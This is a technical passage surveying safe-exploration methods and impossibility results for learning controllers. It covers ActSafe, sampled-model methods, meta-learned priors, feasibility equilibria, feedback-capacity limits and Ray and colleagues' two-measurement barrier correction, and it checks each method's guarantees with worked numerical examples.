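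During exploration, the algorithm picks the safe policy whose path is expected to cross the most uncertain states, regardless of the task's reward. It adds a new policy to the safe set if that policy is similar enough to one whose worst-case cost is far enough below the safety limit to allow for the difference between them. A learner that only maximized reward might never gather the data needed to certify a better policy outside the initial set.

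With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the cost limit, and after finitely many episodes the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one it could have reached safely. The number of exploration episodes sufficient for this grows with 1/ε² and the sixth power of the episode length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies that number by 64, ignoring the slower growth of β and the information term.

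Actual runs were much shorter. On two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe used a Gaussian process and explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the model's mean prediction did incur costs, which is good evidence that the error bars kept ActSafe safe. But the version that used them ended with a lower reward than the others.

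As and colleagues then applied the idea to simulated robots that see through a camera, replacing the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and using disagreement among the networks as the error bar. Newly initialized networks cannot predict what is safe, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behavior. This was less than 5 percent of all the data, and afterwards the robots violated the constraint far less than those trained with competing methods. But a real robot would be most at risk during this warm-up. As and colleagues compare the warm-up to supervised data collection in a controlled setting, and on hardware that supervision would have to keep the robot safe.

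ActSafe requires computing the highest expected cost over an uncertainty set, which is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues replace the set with a finite number of complete models drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The policy must satisfy a slightly tightened cost limit under every model. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, and the tighter limit allows for the remaining difference. As data come in, the algorithm clips each draw to fit within the current error bars.

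"Enough" can be a very large number. For M draws, n state variables and a permitted distance ζ between the closest draw and the truth, the proof requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where φ(ζ) is a positive quantity that rises as ζ shrinks. Even if φ were zero, four state variables with B = 3 and δ = 0.05 would require almost 200 million draws. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice. With fewer draws, however, the evidence for safety is the experiment and no longer the proof.

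The algorithm also explores differently from ActSafe. It pursues the reward from the start, but it must choose a path with at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the best policy for the task already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy meets it, the algorithm stops, because it has nothing important left to learn safely. On the pendulum, it reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

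In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around a pile of tires, with 60 control decisions per second. The team first trained the model on recorded trajectories of the real car, because the task otherwise had no safe starting policy. While learning on the car, the method improved on that policy and stayed safe throughout three repetitions, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. The model was a group of neural networks, which the proof for Gaussian processes does not cover. Someone had to return the car to its starting position after each episode.

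### Safe at each moment or safe for the whole run

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind. Their method learns how likely the system is to be in each state at each time under a given control. From this it derives how likely the system is to be in the safe region and how likely it is to end where a reset is possible. It starts from one control known to be safe and one known to allow a reset, which can be as simple as not acting yet.

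A control counts as safe if, at each moment of the run, the system is inside the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. This is weaker than the chance constraint defined earlier, which applies to whole runs. With ε = 0.1, a different tenth of the runs could be outside the region at each of ten moments, and the control would still count as safe even though every run had left the region once. Lew and colleagues criticize moment-by-moment constraints for this reason and require a single probability bound to cover all constraints at all times.

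The guarantee also requires far more data than any physical experiment could provide. For sufficiently smooth systems, reaching an error level η takes on the order of 1/η³ iterations, and N iterations require about N³ runs of each control. Ignoring constants, an η of 0.1 would take 1,000 iterations, with a billion runs of each control. The simulated test used 1,000 iterations but estimated the probabilities from 200 runs per control.

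In that test, a point moved around a square with strong random disturbances in one area, and each run had to end near the center. Stricter safety thresholds confined the learner to fewer controls, which left it with a poor model of the rest. When it had to be safe and resettable with 90 percent probability, its mean squared error in predicting the probability of safety, from 0 to 1, was 0.70 over a broad sample of controls. Without any threshold, the error was 0.002. The strict model's estimate of safety falls toward zero far from its data, so it probably treated many harmless controls as unsafe. Underestimating safety is better than overestimating it, but it makes such a model of little use for judging controls unlike those already tried.

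### One run without resets

All of these learners can start again after each run. Prajapat and colleagues instead consider a single continuing run in which the system must respect its limits at every time step. They assume bounded noise and require each plan to work for every possible noise sequence. The remaining probability of failure, δ, is the chance that the error bars are wrong. Of the methods in this section with a backup controller, this one and Lew and colleagues' come closest to guaranteeing zero violations.

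Under every plausible model, each plan must respect the limits and end in the region where the backup controller works. Under at least one plausible model, it must also pass through a state where the error bar is wide. Since the dynamics are unknown, the system may never reach that state, but the attempt is informative either way. If the system follows the predicted path, the learner measures the uncertain state. If the system strays further than small model errors could explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner has just collected data there.

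The Lipschitz constant of the controlled dynamics limits how far small errors can carry the system. With a constant of 1.1, errors grow by at most 10 percent per step. If each of 50 steps adds a new error of the same size, the total can reach more than 1,100 times the error of a single step. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow exponentially with the planning horizon whenever this constant exceeds 1. In that case, long plans require a very accurate model.

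SageDynX, a version of the algorithm for learning a task, compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with a worst-case estimate of what a certified plan would earn. When the two are close, the algorithm stops because further exploration cannot improve the result much. Until then, it replans as soon as it has an informative measurement. It always keeps a path back to the backup region but rarely has to take it.

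In simulations of a drone and a race car following set paths, the algorithm's total tracking error was about a tenth that of either a controller that did not learn or a learner that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per decision for the car, which is fast enough for many vehicles but about 30 times longer than the running example allows.

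The method needs a lot of prior knowledge. The backup controller must work under every plausible model, and the learner must be able to steer between any two states of the backup region. SageDynX also assumes that the dynamics inside that region are already known to within a small error, so what remains to be learned safely is the dynamics outside it.

### Learning before any action is certified

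*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) uses neither a backup controller nor a prior model. The system is control-affine, with unknown drift and input matrix. The designer must still know a barrier function h, a bound on how fast the state can move, and the smoothness bound B. There must also always be an action that satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin, though the learner does not yet know which one.

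When the model is good enough, the controller works like an ordinary safety filter, except that it subtracts the error bar from the predicted dh/dt before testing the barrier inequality. With little data, the error bar is so wide that no action passes. The controller then adds the error bar instead and applies the action with the highest resulting dh/dt. If this optimistic estimate was justified, the system moves away from danger. If not, the measurement lowers the estimate for that action, and the controller tries another.

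Until an action passes the test, the controller's actions are uncertified and may well push the system toward the boundary. The system is protected during this phase because the state needs time to get there. The speed bound gives the earliest moment the state could reach the boundary, and the algorithm takes the required number of measurements before then. By the theorem, a certified action will become available before the state reaches the boundary if there are enough measurements.

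Suppose the actions in the running example range from −1 to 1, so that the state can move at up to 1.3 per second. Without knowing the input matrix, the learner cannot tell which way an action pushes the state, and it may try +1 first. A state starting at 0.1999 would reach the boundary in 77 microseconds, before the first quarter-millisecond sampling interval ends. If the state starts at 0.1, the paper's rule allows 58 milliseconds, enough for about 230 measurements. The method therefore suits a system that starts well inside its safe set and has a fast sensor.

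The number of measurements needed is less certain than the theorem implies. Partway through, the proof replaces this number with a power of itself (the sixth power for a system with two state variables and one action), and the final formula does not convert back. If the formula gave 20, the proof as written would seem to show only that 20⁶, or 64 million, measurements are enough.

In their simulations, Capone and colleagues allowed a measurement every 10 microseconds instead of using the formula, which they consider conservative. A car with adaptive cruise control kept a safe distance throughout a 100-second run, although the filter had no certified action for much of the first 6 seconds. A quadrotor got past this phase in about 2 seconds. Both started with ten data points for tuning the kernel, and the quadrotor's controller also knew part of the model. In 100 further simulations of each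 system from varied starting points, some runs failed at low sampling rates even with the optimistic choice of action. Runs with random exploratory actions failed more often.

### Learning the prior from related systems

Lew and colleagues shorten the dangerous phase by moving most of the learning offline. Their example is a robot that assists astronauts and has to move payloads of unknown mass. The engineers have data from many similar systems, either from earlier operation or from simulations with varied parameters, and use it to train a neural network. The network's output is a list of features φ(x, u), and the model of the unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of them:

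θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + … .

Only the network's last-layer weights θ differ from one system to the next. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training on many related problems prepares a model to adapt quickly to a new one. Offline training also produces a starting estimate of the weights and a measure of how much they vary. On the new robot, the algorithm updates only these weights, using ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

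The number of measurements needed now depends mainly on the number of weights and no longer on the volume of the state space. The running example is an extreme case. If offline training shows that every system in the family has a drift of the form ax, only one weight is left to learn.

During operation, the robot checks whether it can reach its goal safely under every plausible set of weights. If it cannot, it makes an exploratory trip that ends back in the region where its backup controller works, updates the weights and checks again. Such a trip always exists, because following the backup controller for one step counts as a trip. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies all constraints at all times, however long the task takes. If an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal, this guarantee still holds, but the robot keeps exploring and never arrives.

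This guarantee applies from the robot's first movement on the new system. The risk lies in the offline stage, which the theorem does not cover. If the training data came from real machines, someone had to operate them safely. The theorem also assumes that the features can represent the new system exactly and that the starting estimate does not understate its uncertainty. Lew and colleagues suggest checking both assumptions on held-out data before deployment, but this only tests them on systems like those already in the collection.

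Suppose the real drift in the running example were 1.5x + 0.1, because of a constant push that no training system had. At the lower boundary, x = −0.2, the drift is −0.2, so a learner measuring there would estimate a = 1. It would then predict a drift of 0.2 at the upper boundary, where the true value is 0.4. An action of −0.2 would look safe there, but the state would leave the safe set at a rate of 0.2. More measurements at the lower boundary would make this worse by narrowing the error bar around the wrong value of a.

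### When more samples no longer enlarge the safe region

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that a safe learner may not discover everything that is safe, even with a correct uncertainty set and unlimited time. They define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs from which the system can stay within its limits forever under every plausible model. A larger zone supplies more data, which make the model more precise, and a more precise model enlarges the zone. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

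The learner can collect data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data support inferences about the outside. A continuity assumption allows such inferences, and in this paper it is a Lipschitz constant L. Yang and colleagues even give the learner ideal conditions, with no noise, complete data on every pair in the zone, and the freedom to start the system in any state there.

A small example shows how the process can stall. A robot moves along positions 0 to 5, and position 6 is a cliff. The action "back" always moves it one position toward 0, but the robot has confirmed this only for positions 0 to 3. Since "back" leads from 3 to 2, if L is 2, "back" from 4 must lead to a position within 2 of position 2, so to 4 at worst. The robot can therefore start safely at 4, where it observes that "back" leads to 3. The same reasoning then shows that position 5 is safe, and the robot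 has found the entire safe region.

If the robot knows only that L is at most 3, "back" at position 4 could lead to 5, and "back" at position 5 could lead over the cliff. Position 4 therefore stays off limits, although it is actually safe. More runs between 0 and 3 would not change this, because the model there is already exact. Only better prior knowledge, such as a proof that L is at most 2, would let the robot continue.

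Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain from one round to the next. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process reaches equilibrium after finitely many rounds. Finding the most precise model exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is efficient in every case, so their practical algorithm uses an approximation. On classic control tasks, it reached equilibrium within a few rounds without violating any constraint.

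The methods based on Gaussian processes have a similar limit. In the theorems of Prajapat and colleagues and of Vignola and colleagues, the "best" policy is the best among those that a continuous chain of safe policies connects to the starting ones. If a better policy lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, the learner can meet its guarantee without ever finding it. Brogat-Motte and colleagues found that exploration slowed in their simulations wherever the probability of staying safe was close to the threshold, and they note that such bottlenecks can stop it altogether. To get past one, the learner needs stronger prior knowledge or a second safe starting point on the other side.

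## What no controller can guarantee with too little data

Every method so far starts from prior knowledge, such as an accurate simulator, a smoothness bound or a backup controller. Without enough of it, a better algorithm may not help, because several theorems prove that no controller can provide certain guarantees. Each theorem depends on particular assumptions, and an extra piece of prior knowledge or a faster sensor often removes the limit.

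### One measurement on the boundary

Ray and colleagues prove that no controller can guarantee zero-violation safety if it knows the input matrix g exactly but has no bound on the drift f and has measured only the initial state x₀. The proof assumes that x₀ lies on the boundary of the safe set and that the gradient ∇h of the barrier function is nonzero there.

The proof takes only a few lines. The controller must choose its first action u₀ from x₀ alone, so the choice cannot depend on the drift. For any u₀, one possible drift satisfies

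f(x₀) = −∇h(x₀) − g(x₀)u₀.

The second term cancels the effect of the action, and the first points straight out of the safe set. The barrier function then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x₀) · (f(x₀) + g(x₀)u₀) = −‖∇h(x₀)‖²,

which is negative. Since h is zero on the boundary, it is negative an instant later, and the system has left the safe set.

At the upper boundary of the running example, where the gradient is −10, suppose the controller applies −0.3, the correct action for the true drift. If the drift were 10.3 instead, the state would move outward at a rate of 10. An action of −1,000 fails in the same way if the drift is 1,010. Both drifts can be constant across all states, and a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so a smoothness bound would not rule them out. Choosing the action at random does not restore the guarantee either. If the size of the action is below 1,000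 in 99 percent of cases, a constant drift of 1,000 pushes the state out in all of those cases.

The proof requires the system to start exactly on the boundary. If it starts inside the safe set, a controller can in principle keep it there using only the current state, by pushing inward with a force that grows without limit as the state nears the boundary. In the running example, the action −1/(0.2 − x) eventually overcomes any drift that is finite on the safe set. But the action reaches −10,000 at x = 0.1999, and the method needs continuous measurement. A digital controller holds each action until the next measurement, and a large enough constant drift can carry the state out of the safe set before then, wherever it started. From x = 0.1, with a quarter of a millisecond between measurements, a drift that exceeds the opposing action by a little more than 400 is enough.

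A bound on the drift removes the limit if the actuators are strong enough. In one dimension, a drift of at most F requires an action of size F/|g| in the right direction. In the running example, the designer knew earlier that the drift at the upper boundary was at most 1, so an action of −1 was safe without any measurement of the motion. If the actuators can deliver only 0.5, the controller can still apply −0.5. That is enough for the true drift of 0.3, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

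The bound only has to hold where the state could leave. Similarly, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) report in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that, for a given nominal controller, a constraint learned from data can be inaccurate in most places as long as it excludes a critical subset of the state-action pairs that would cause failure.

Without a bound, the controller needs information about how the state moves. A second measurement shortly after the first provides it, as the next section explains.

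### How much uncertainty feedback can overcome

A controller that observes a long run keeps learning about the system, but it may still lose control. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys what feedback can achieve for the system

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

Time advances in steps, the state x is a single number, and w is a bounded disturbance. The unknown function f gives the state that would come next without any action or disturbance. The controller can use every earlier state and action, but nobody resets the system. The goal is only boundedness, so the state may move far from its starting point but must not grow without limit.

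The result depends on the generalized Lipschitz constant of f. This is the smallest L such that, for every L′ above L, some number c satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L′|x − y| + c

for all x and y. Because of the allowance c, f can have jumps of limited size, and L describes only how fast f changes over long distances.

In 2000, Xie and Guo proved that one controller can keep the state bounded for every f with L below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914. At or above this value, every controller fails for some f. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, call this number the Xie-Guo constant. If L is below 1, the state stays bounded without any control, so feedback raises the limit from 1 to about 2.914.

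The controller that achieves this uses a nearest-neighbor estimate:

1. Find the earlier state closest to the current one.
2. Take the state that followed it and subtract the action applied at the time. The result is the value of f at that earlier state, apart from the disturbance, and it serves as the estimate of f at the current state.
3. Apply an action that cancels this estimate and adds the midpoint of the range of states visited so far.

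If the estimate is exact, the next state is the midpoint. When the current state is within a small distance of an earlier one, the controller aims for the task's target instead.

A short calculation, ignoring the disturbance and c, shows where the constant comes from. Suppose the current state lies outside the range of all earlier states, at a distance d from the nearest one. The estimate of f can then be wrong by Ld, so the next state can land that far from the midpoint. If R is half the width of the visited range, including the current state, the next state lies Ld − R outside it. Each such excursion also widens the range, which makes the next one smaller. In the worst case, the excursions follow

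d(t+1) = (L + ½)d(t) − Ld(t−1).

With L = 2 and a first excursion of 1, the next three are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375, and then the state lands inside the visited range. With L = 3, the next three are 2.5, 5.75 and 12.6, and the excursions continue without end. The behavior changes at L = 3/2 + √2, the larger solution of (L + ½)² = 4L. The smaller solution, about 0.09, is in the range where the system needs no control.

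Aiming for a different point would not help, because once the controller fixes its action, the two extreme values of f lead to next states 2Ld apart, so at least one of them is Ld or more from the midpoint. A complete proof must also cover states that fall between earlier ones.

Knowing the form of f can raise the limit considerably. Guo describes a system in which f is an unknown number θ times a known function that grows like x^b. With Gaussian noise, a controller that estimates θ by least squares keeps the system stable for every b below 4, even though the function grows faster than linearly when b is above 1. For b of 4 or more, every controller has a positive probability of failing to stabilize the system. This limit exists because noise leaves a small error in the estimate of θ, which the steep function amplifies at every step. Without noise, the system is easy to control at any rate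 of growth.

More unknown parameters lower the limit further. Guo gives a test for sums of powers of x, each with its own unknown coefficient. By this test, no controller can stabilize θ₁x³ + θ₂x², although least squares can stabilize θx³ alone.

### Lower limits in higher dimensions

The calculation above relies on the visited states forming an interval, so it does not extend to states with several components. In *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, Liu (2026) solves the problem by treating it as a game in which the controller picks an action and an adversary then picks the value of f at the current state. The adversary wins if the state grows without limit while the chosen values remain consistent with the Lipschitz constant.

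Liu proves that every dimension d has an exact threshold, Γ_d. A single controller keeps the state bounded for every f with L below the threshold. At or above it, every controller fails for some f, even without any disturbance. The threshold never rises as dimensions are added, and for large d it behaves like

Γ_d ≈ 1 + (ln d)/(2d).

| Dimensions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 + √2, about 2.914 |
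| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.914 |
| 100 | between 1 and 1.141 |
| 1,000 | between 1 and 1.020 |

Feedback adds very little in high dimensions if f can be any function with the given L, since the state already stays bounded without control when L is below 1. In one dimension, a state outside the visited range must be to the left or the right of it, so a few excursions cover most of the space. In 100 dimensions, the state can keep moving in new directions, where every earlier state is far away and gives little information about f.

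A version of the nearest-neighbor controller still works in every dimension for values of L slightly above 1. It aims for the starting state instead of the midpoint, and it does not need L or the size of the disturbance as inputs. Liu proves that it works in two dimensions for every L below 1.4.

These thresholds apply when each component of the next state can depend on every component of the current one. If the designer knows that the components do not affect each other, the system splits into d separate systems, each with a limit of 2.914. Li and Shi study a case in between, a network of nodes that all have the same unknown f and influence each other through links of known weight. The limit for the network is 2.914 divided by the largest total weight of the links into any node. If that node has three incoming links of weight 1, L has to be below 0.97.

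Memory in the system has a similar effect. If the next state depends on the last two states, a condition in Guo's survey rules out every controller once L reaches about 1.8. Guo leaves open whether a controller exists for all smaller values.

### The time between measurements

All these limits assume a fixed time step, during which the controller cannot respond. In continuous time, a faster sensor shortens that step. Guo considers a system dx/dt = f(x) + u with one state variable, where the unknown f satisfies |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c. The controller measures the state at regular intervals and holds its action constant between measurements.

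If L times the sampling interval is greater than 7.53, no controller can keep every such system bounded. If the product is less than ln 4, about 1.386, a suitable controller exists. Guo describes closing the gap between the two values as an open question.

The running example has L = 1.5, so a controller exists for intervals up to 0.92 seconds, but none exists for intervals over 5.02 seconds. With measurements every 6 seconds, the product of L and the interval is 9. For any controller, there is then an f for which the lower bound on the state's distance from zero grows by a factor of 4.5 per interval. A fast enough sensor removes this limit for any L, but the designer must know roughly how large L is to choose the interval.

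### From boundedness to a safe set

In the running example, the nominal controller takes the state out of the safe set in about a millisecond, so an interval of 0.92 seconds would be useless for safety. That interval is so much longer because its controller only has to keep the state from growing forever.

The impossibility results still carry over to safety. A controller that kept the state inside a bounded safe set for every f would also keep it bounded, so if no controller can guarantee boundedness, none can guarantee safety. The positive results do not carry over, because a bounded state can still leave the safe set. In the calculation with L = 2, well below the Xie-Guo constant, the visited range grows to 5.6 times the size of the first excursion before the state starts landing inside that range, and the safe set may be much smaller.

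The first excursion can also have any size. L limits the differences between values of f, but not the value of f at the starting state. Even with L = 0, f could be a constant that moves the state out of the safe set in one step. The impossibility with one measurement therefore applies here for every L.

A known bound on the total error removes this limit here too. Suppose the safe set runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the designer can predict f at every state in it. If the prediction error and the disturbance together never exceed 0.2, an action that cancels the prediction always keeps the next state in the safe set. The controller needs no samples for this, whatever the value of L.

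### What a known safe policy contributes

In a CMDP with random transitions, a known safe policy takes the place of a known bound. Suppose a learner has two untried actions, one of which exceeds the cost limit, and cannot tell them apart. The first action it tries could be the one that exceeds the limit, so it cannot guarantee a safe first episode.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show how much a safe policy helps. Their learner runs K episodes of H steps each, and the expected cost of every episode should stay within a limit. Regret is the total reward the learner loses over all episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies the limit. For most of the earlier algorithms the paper lists, both regret and total violation can grow in proportion to √K.

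Their first algorithm starts with a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. It works in two phases:

1. Run the safe policy and estimate its cost, adding an allowance for error. Continue until this cautious estimate falls below the halfway point between the policy's true cost and the limit.
2. From then on, consider every policy whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit, and run the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

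With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and regret still grows only in proportion to √K. The margin makes this possible because, once the learner has measured the safe policy well enough, slightly different policies must also be within the limit, and running them provides data about new actions.

The first phase can be very long. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and for margins below 1, the proof gives an upper bound of H⁴S³A/margin² episodes, with H steps per episode, S states and A actions. With ten steps per episode, ten states, four actions and a margin of 0.5, the bound is 160 million episodes. A larger margin shortens this phase, so a very cautious starting policy is more useful than one that barely satisfies the limit.

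The second algorithm is for a learner that knows a policy with a given level of safety exists, but not which policy it is. In episode k, it tightens the cost limit by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√k. The learner violates the original limit in early episodes, but the tighter limit makes later ones safer than necessary. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant no matter how many episodes follow.

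This guarantee limits only the net total of violations, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The constant is also large. In the same example, its main term is about 160 million times the largest possible violation in one episode, so even a learner that violated the limit as badly as possible every time would satisfy the bound for the first 160 million episodes. Knowing a safe policy removes these violations, but the guarantee still covers only the expected cost.

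### When every unsafe step counts

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses a stricter measure. Every state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold. Each step in an unsafe state adds the excess to the total violation, and safe steps subtract nothing from it. The learner gets only a noisy measurement of a state's cost, and only by visiting that state.

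A learner with low regret provably accumulates violations in some environment. Let T = HK be the total number of steps. If the expected regret is at most T/24 in every environment, then the expected violation is at least of order √(ST) in some environment. The condition on regret is mild. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it allows the learner to lose about 4 percent of the largest possible total reward. Because this limit is proportional to T, any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T eventually satisfies it.

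The proof uses an environment in which the learner chooses one of n final states and stays there for the rest of the episode. One is safe but gives no reward, and the others give a reward of 1 per step. In one version of the environment, every rewarding state exceeds the threshold by a tiny amount Δ. In each other version, one rewarding state is safe.

A learner that always chose the state with no reward would never violate the constraint, but it would have high regret in the versions where a rewarding state is safe. It therefore has to keep visiting rewarding states until it knows which version it is in. With noise of size 1, detecting that a state exceeds the threshold by Δ takes about 1/Δ² readings of each state, or n/Δ² in total. If Δ is about √(n/T), the learner runs out of time before it can tell. By then it has spent a large share of its T steps in states that exceed the threshold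 by Δ, so its total violation is about √(nT).

For S = 10 and a million steps, √(ST) is about 3,200, but the proof's constant is so small that it guarantees a violation of only about 25. The growth with T is more important than this figure. The total violation keeps rising, even though the average per step falls toward zero.

A known safe policy does not remove this limit. In the proof, the state without reward is safe in every version, and the argument still works if the learner knows this and the state's cost is far below the threshold. The first algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues can use such a margin because it has to satisfy its constraint only on average. It can occasionally visit a doubtful state if the expected cost of the episode stays low enough, whereas under a step-wise constraint the cost of each visit must be within the threshold.

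The constraint can also slow learning. Xiong and colleagues construct environments in which an unsafe state has a clearly higher reward than any other. A learner without constraints finds this state quickly, and its regret over T steps can grow as slowly as T^(1/4). A learner that keeps its total violation to the order of √T has to choose among safe options whose rewards barely differ, and its regret grows at least as fast as √T. After a million steps, ignoring constants and other factors, these rates give regrets of about 32 and 1,000.

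The √(ST) limit on violations depends on unsafe states that are almost safe. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the learner can identify it after a limited number of visits. Xiong and colleagues give an algorithm whose total violation is then of the order of

S/gap + S²AH²,

which does not grow with T, apart from a logarithm. The algorithm treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise. It also works backward from the unsafe states it has found, to avoid any state from which every action might lead to one of them.

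With a gap of 0.1 and the same ten states, four actions and ten steps, the first term is 100 and the second is 40,000. The second term comes from transitions that the learner has never seen and therefore treats as impossible. Up to 4,000 such transitions can occur, and each can make the rest of an episode unsafe. If the learner knew from the start which transitions were possible, even without knowing their probabilities, only the first term would remain.

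## Correcting the action from the last two measurements

A controller that has measured only the current state cannot guarantee zero-violation safety against an unbounded drift. Ray and colleagues show that one more measurement, taken a moment earlier, can be enough. Their controller stores only the previous state and action, and it does not model the drift. To make up for the missing samples, the designer must know enough about the input matrix to tell in which directions actions push the state, and roughly how hard.

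### How the drift cancels

Let u_last be the action in force until now, and ẋ⁻ the rate of change of the state just before the present moment. Then

ẋ⁻ = f(x) + g(x)u_last.

When the controller switches to a new action u, the state has not yet moved, so the drift is still f(x). Only the second term changes, and the new rate of change is

ẋ⁺ = ẋ⁻ + g(x)(u − u_last).

The drift f has dropped out, so a controller that has measured ẋ⁻ and knows g(x) can predict the immediate effect of any new action. It gets ẋ⁻ from two measurements by subtracting the earlier state from the later one and dividing by the time between them.

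Ray and colleagues choose the new action with the formula

u = u_last − ĝ⁺Γẋ⁻.

The product Γẋ⁻ is the velocity to be subtracted, and ĝ⁺, an approximate inverse of the input matrix, converts it into a change of action. In the running example, g is 1, so ĝ⁺ is 1, and Γ is a single number, which the paper sets to 4. At x = 0.1999, the nominal action is −0.1999 and the state moves outward at 0.09995. The correction, which is calculated without using the number 1.5, changes the action to −0.1999 − 4 × 0.09995 = −0.5997. The velocity becomes −0.29985, so the state moves inward.

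### Which corrections are large enough

Besides the barrier function φ, the method has two settings, a threshold θ and a minimum rate η. The filter leaves the nominal action unchanged while φ(x) is above θ and corrects it otherwise. During a correction, φ must rise at a rate of at least η. In the running example, φ(x) = 1 − 25x² and θ = 0.001. The starting state has φ = 0.00099975, which is below θ, so the filter intervenes at once.

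With several state variables, the designer needs a singular value decomposition of the input matrix, g = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U, written U₁ to U_d for d state variables, are perpendicular directions in the state space, and the columns of V are the matching combinations of actions. The singular values λ₁ to λ_d, on the diagonal of Σ, measure how strongly each combination pushes the state. The designer must know U and V exactly, but for each λ_i needs only an estimate λ̂_i and two positive factors m_i and M_i such that m_iλ̂_i ≤ λ_i ≤ M_iλ̂_i. The approximate inverse ĝ⁺ uses these estimates in place of the true values.

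At each step the controller computes β_i = ∇φ · U_i, the part of the gradient that lies along direction i, and

α = (∇φ · ẋ⁻ − η)/‖∇φ‖².

It then picks any Γ that satisfies one inequality for each direction:

| | β_i ≥ 0 | β_i < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 0 | U_i · Γẋ⁻ < αβ_i/M_i | U_i · Γẋ⁻ > αβ_i/M_i |
| α < 0 | U_i · Γẋ⁻ < αβ_i/m_i | U_i · Γẋ⁻ > αβ_i/m_i |

In the running example, where g is known exactly, these reduce to

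Γẋ⁻ > ẋ⁻ + η/|∇φ|.

The correction must cancel the outward velocity and then add enough inward velocity to raise φ at the rate η. The gradient at 0.1999 has size 9.995, so for η = 2.9 any Γ above 3.9 is large enough.

Uncertainty about g makes the corrections larger. In a vehicle experiment, the paper uses factors of m = 0.2 and M = 5. When φ is falling, the correction must be five times as large as with an exact estimate, in case the actions are weak. If the actions are strong, this correction is 25 times as large as necessary.

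### Why the barrier value rises

The proof substitutes the corrected action into the velocity and multiplies by the gradient. The rate of change of φ after the correction equals the rate before it minus the sum of

β_i (λ_i/λ̂_i)(U_i · Γẋ⁻)

over all directions. By the definition of α, the rate before the correction is η + αΣβ_i², because the squares of the β_i add up to ‖∇φ‖². Combining the two gives

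dφ/dt = η + Σ β_i [αβ_i − (λ_i/λ̂_i)(U_i · Γẋ⁻)].

The inequalities in the table make every term of the sum positive or zero for every λ_i in its permitted range, so φ rises at η or faster. In the running example with Γ = 4, φ was falling at 1.0 per second and now rises at 3.0.

The action jumps when the filter intervenes, so the path of the state has corners where an ordinary derivative does not exist. Ray and colleagues therefore prove a version of Nagumo's theorem that needs only the derivative looking forward in time. Suppose φ starts above θ and is later below it. Before that later time, there must be a last moment when φ equals θ. From then on the filter is active and φ keeps rising, so it cannot have fallen below θ. The set where φ ≥ θ is therefore forward invariant, and it lies inside the safe set.

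The same minimum rate ensures that a system starting at x₀ outside this set enters it within (θ − φ(x₀))/η. From x₀ = 0.25, where φ is −0.5625, this limit is 0.19 seconds for η = 2.9 and 5.6 milliseconds for η = 100. The faster recovery needs an initial action of about −8.4, compared with −0.25 from the nominal controller.

### Why Γ has to change at every step

A Γ that works for an outward velocity can be harmful for an inward one. Suppose the state is still in the correction zone at the next measurement and is moving inward at 0.29985. Applying Γ = 4 again would change the action from −0.5997 to +0.5997 and send the state outward at about 0.9, nine times the original speed, because with g = 1 a fixed Γ of 4 multiplies the velocity by −3 each time. The inequalities prevent this by requiring Γ to be below about 0.03 for the inward velocity. Setting Γ = 0, which leaves the action unchanged,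 satisfies them.

In the test from 0.1999, a fixed value does no harm. If the controller holds the corrected action for one sampling interval of 0.25 milliseconds, φ rises to about 0.00175 and the nominal controller takes over again. The state drifts back to the threshold in about three intervals and is moving outward when it arrives, so the next correction also works.

The paper lists only Γ = 4 for this system. If Γ stayed at 4 and the state instead started at 0.25, outside the safe set, the state would swing back and forth with growing speed, reach 0.267, and enter the safe set on the seventh interval at a speed of 273. This could look like a quick recovery on a plot covering a quarter of a second, but the theorem requires φ to rise steadily, and here it would not.

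The inequalities also have no solution when the measured velocity is zero, because Γẋ⁻ is then zero for every Γ. This happens at the first step, since the printed algorithm sets the previous state equal to the initial one. The proof uses Γ and ẋ⁻ only through their product, so the controller can avoid both difficulties by choosing that product directly as a vector y and applying u = u_last − ĝ⁺y. The inequalities then set a separate limit on each component of y and always have a solution. The controller still needs a real second measurement before the correction is meaningful.

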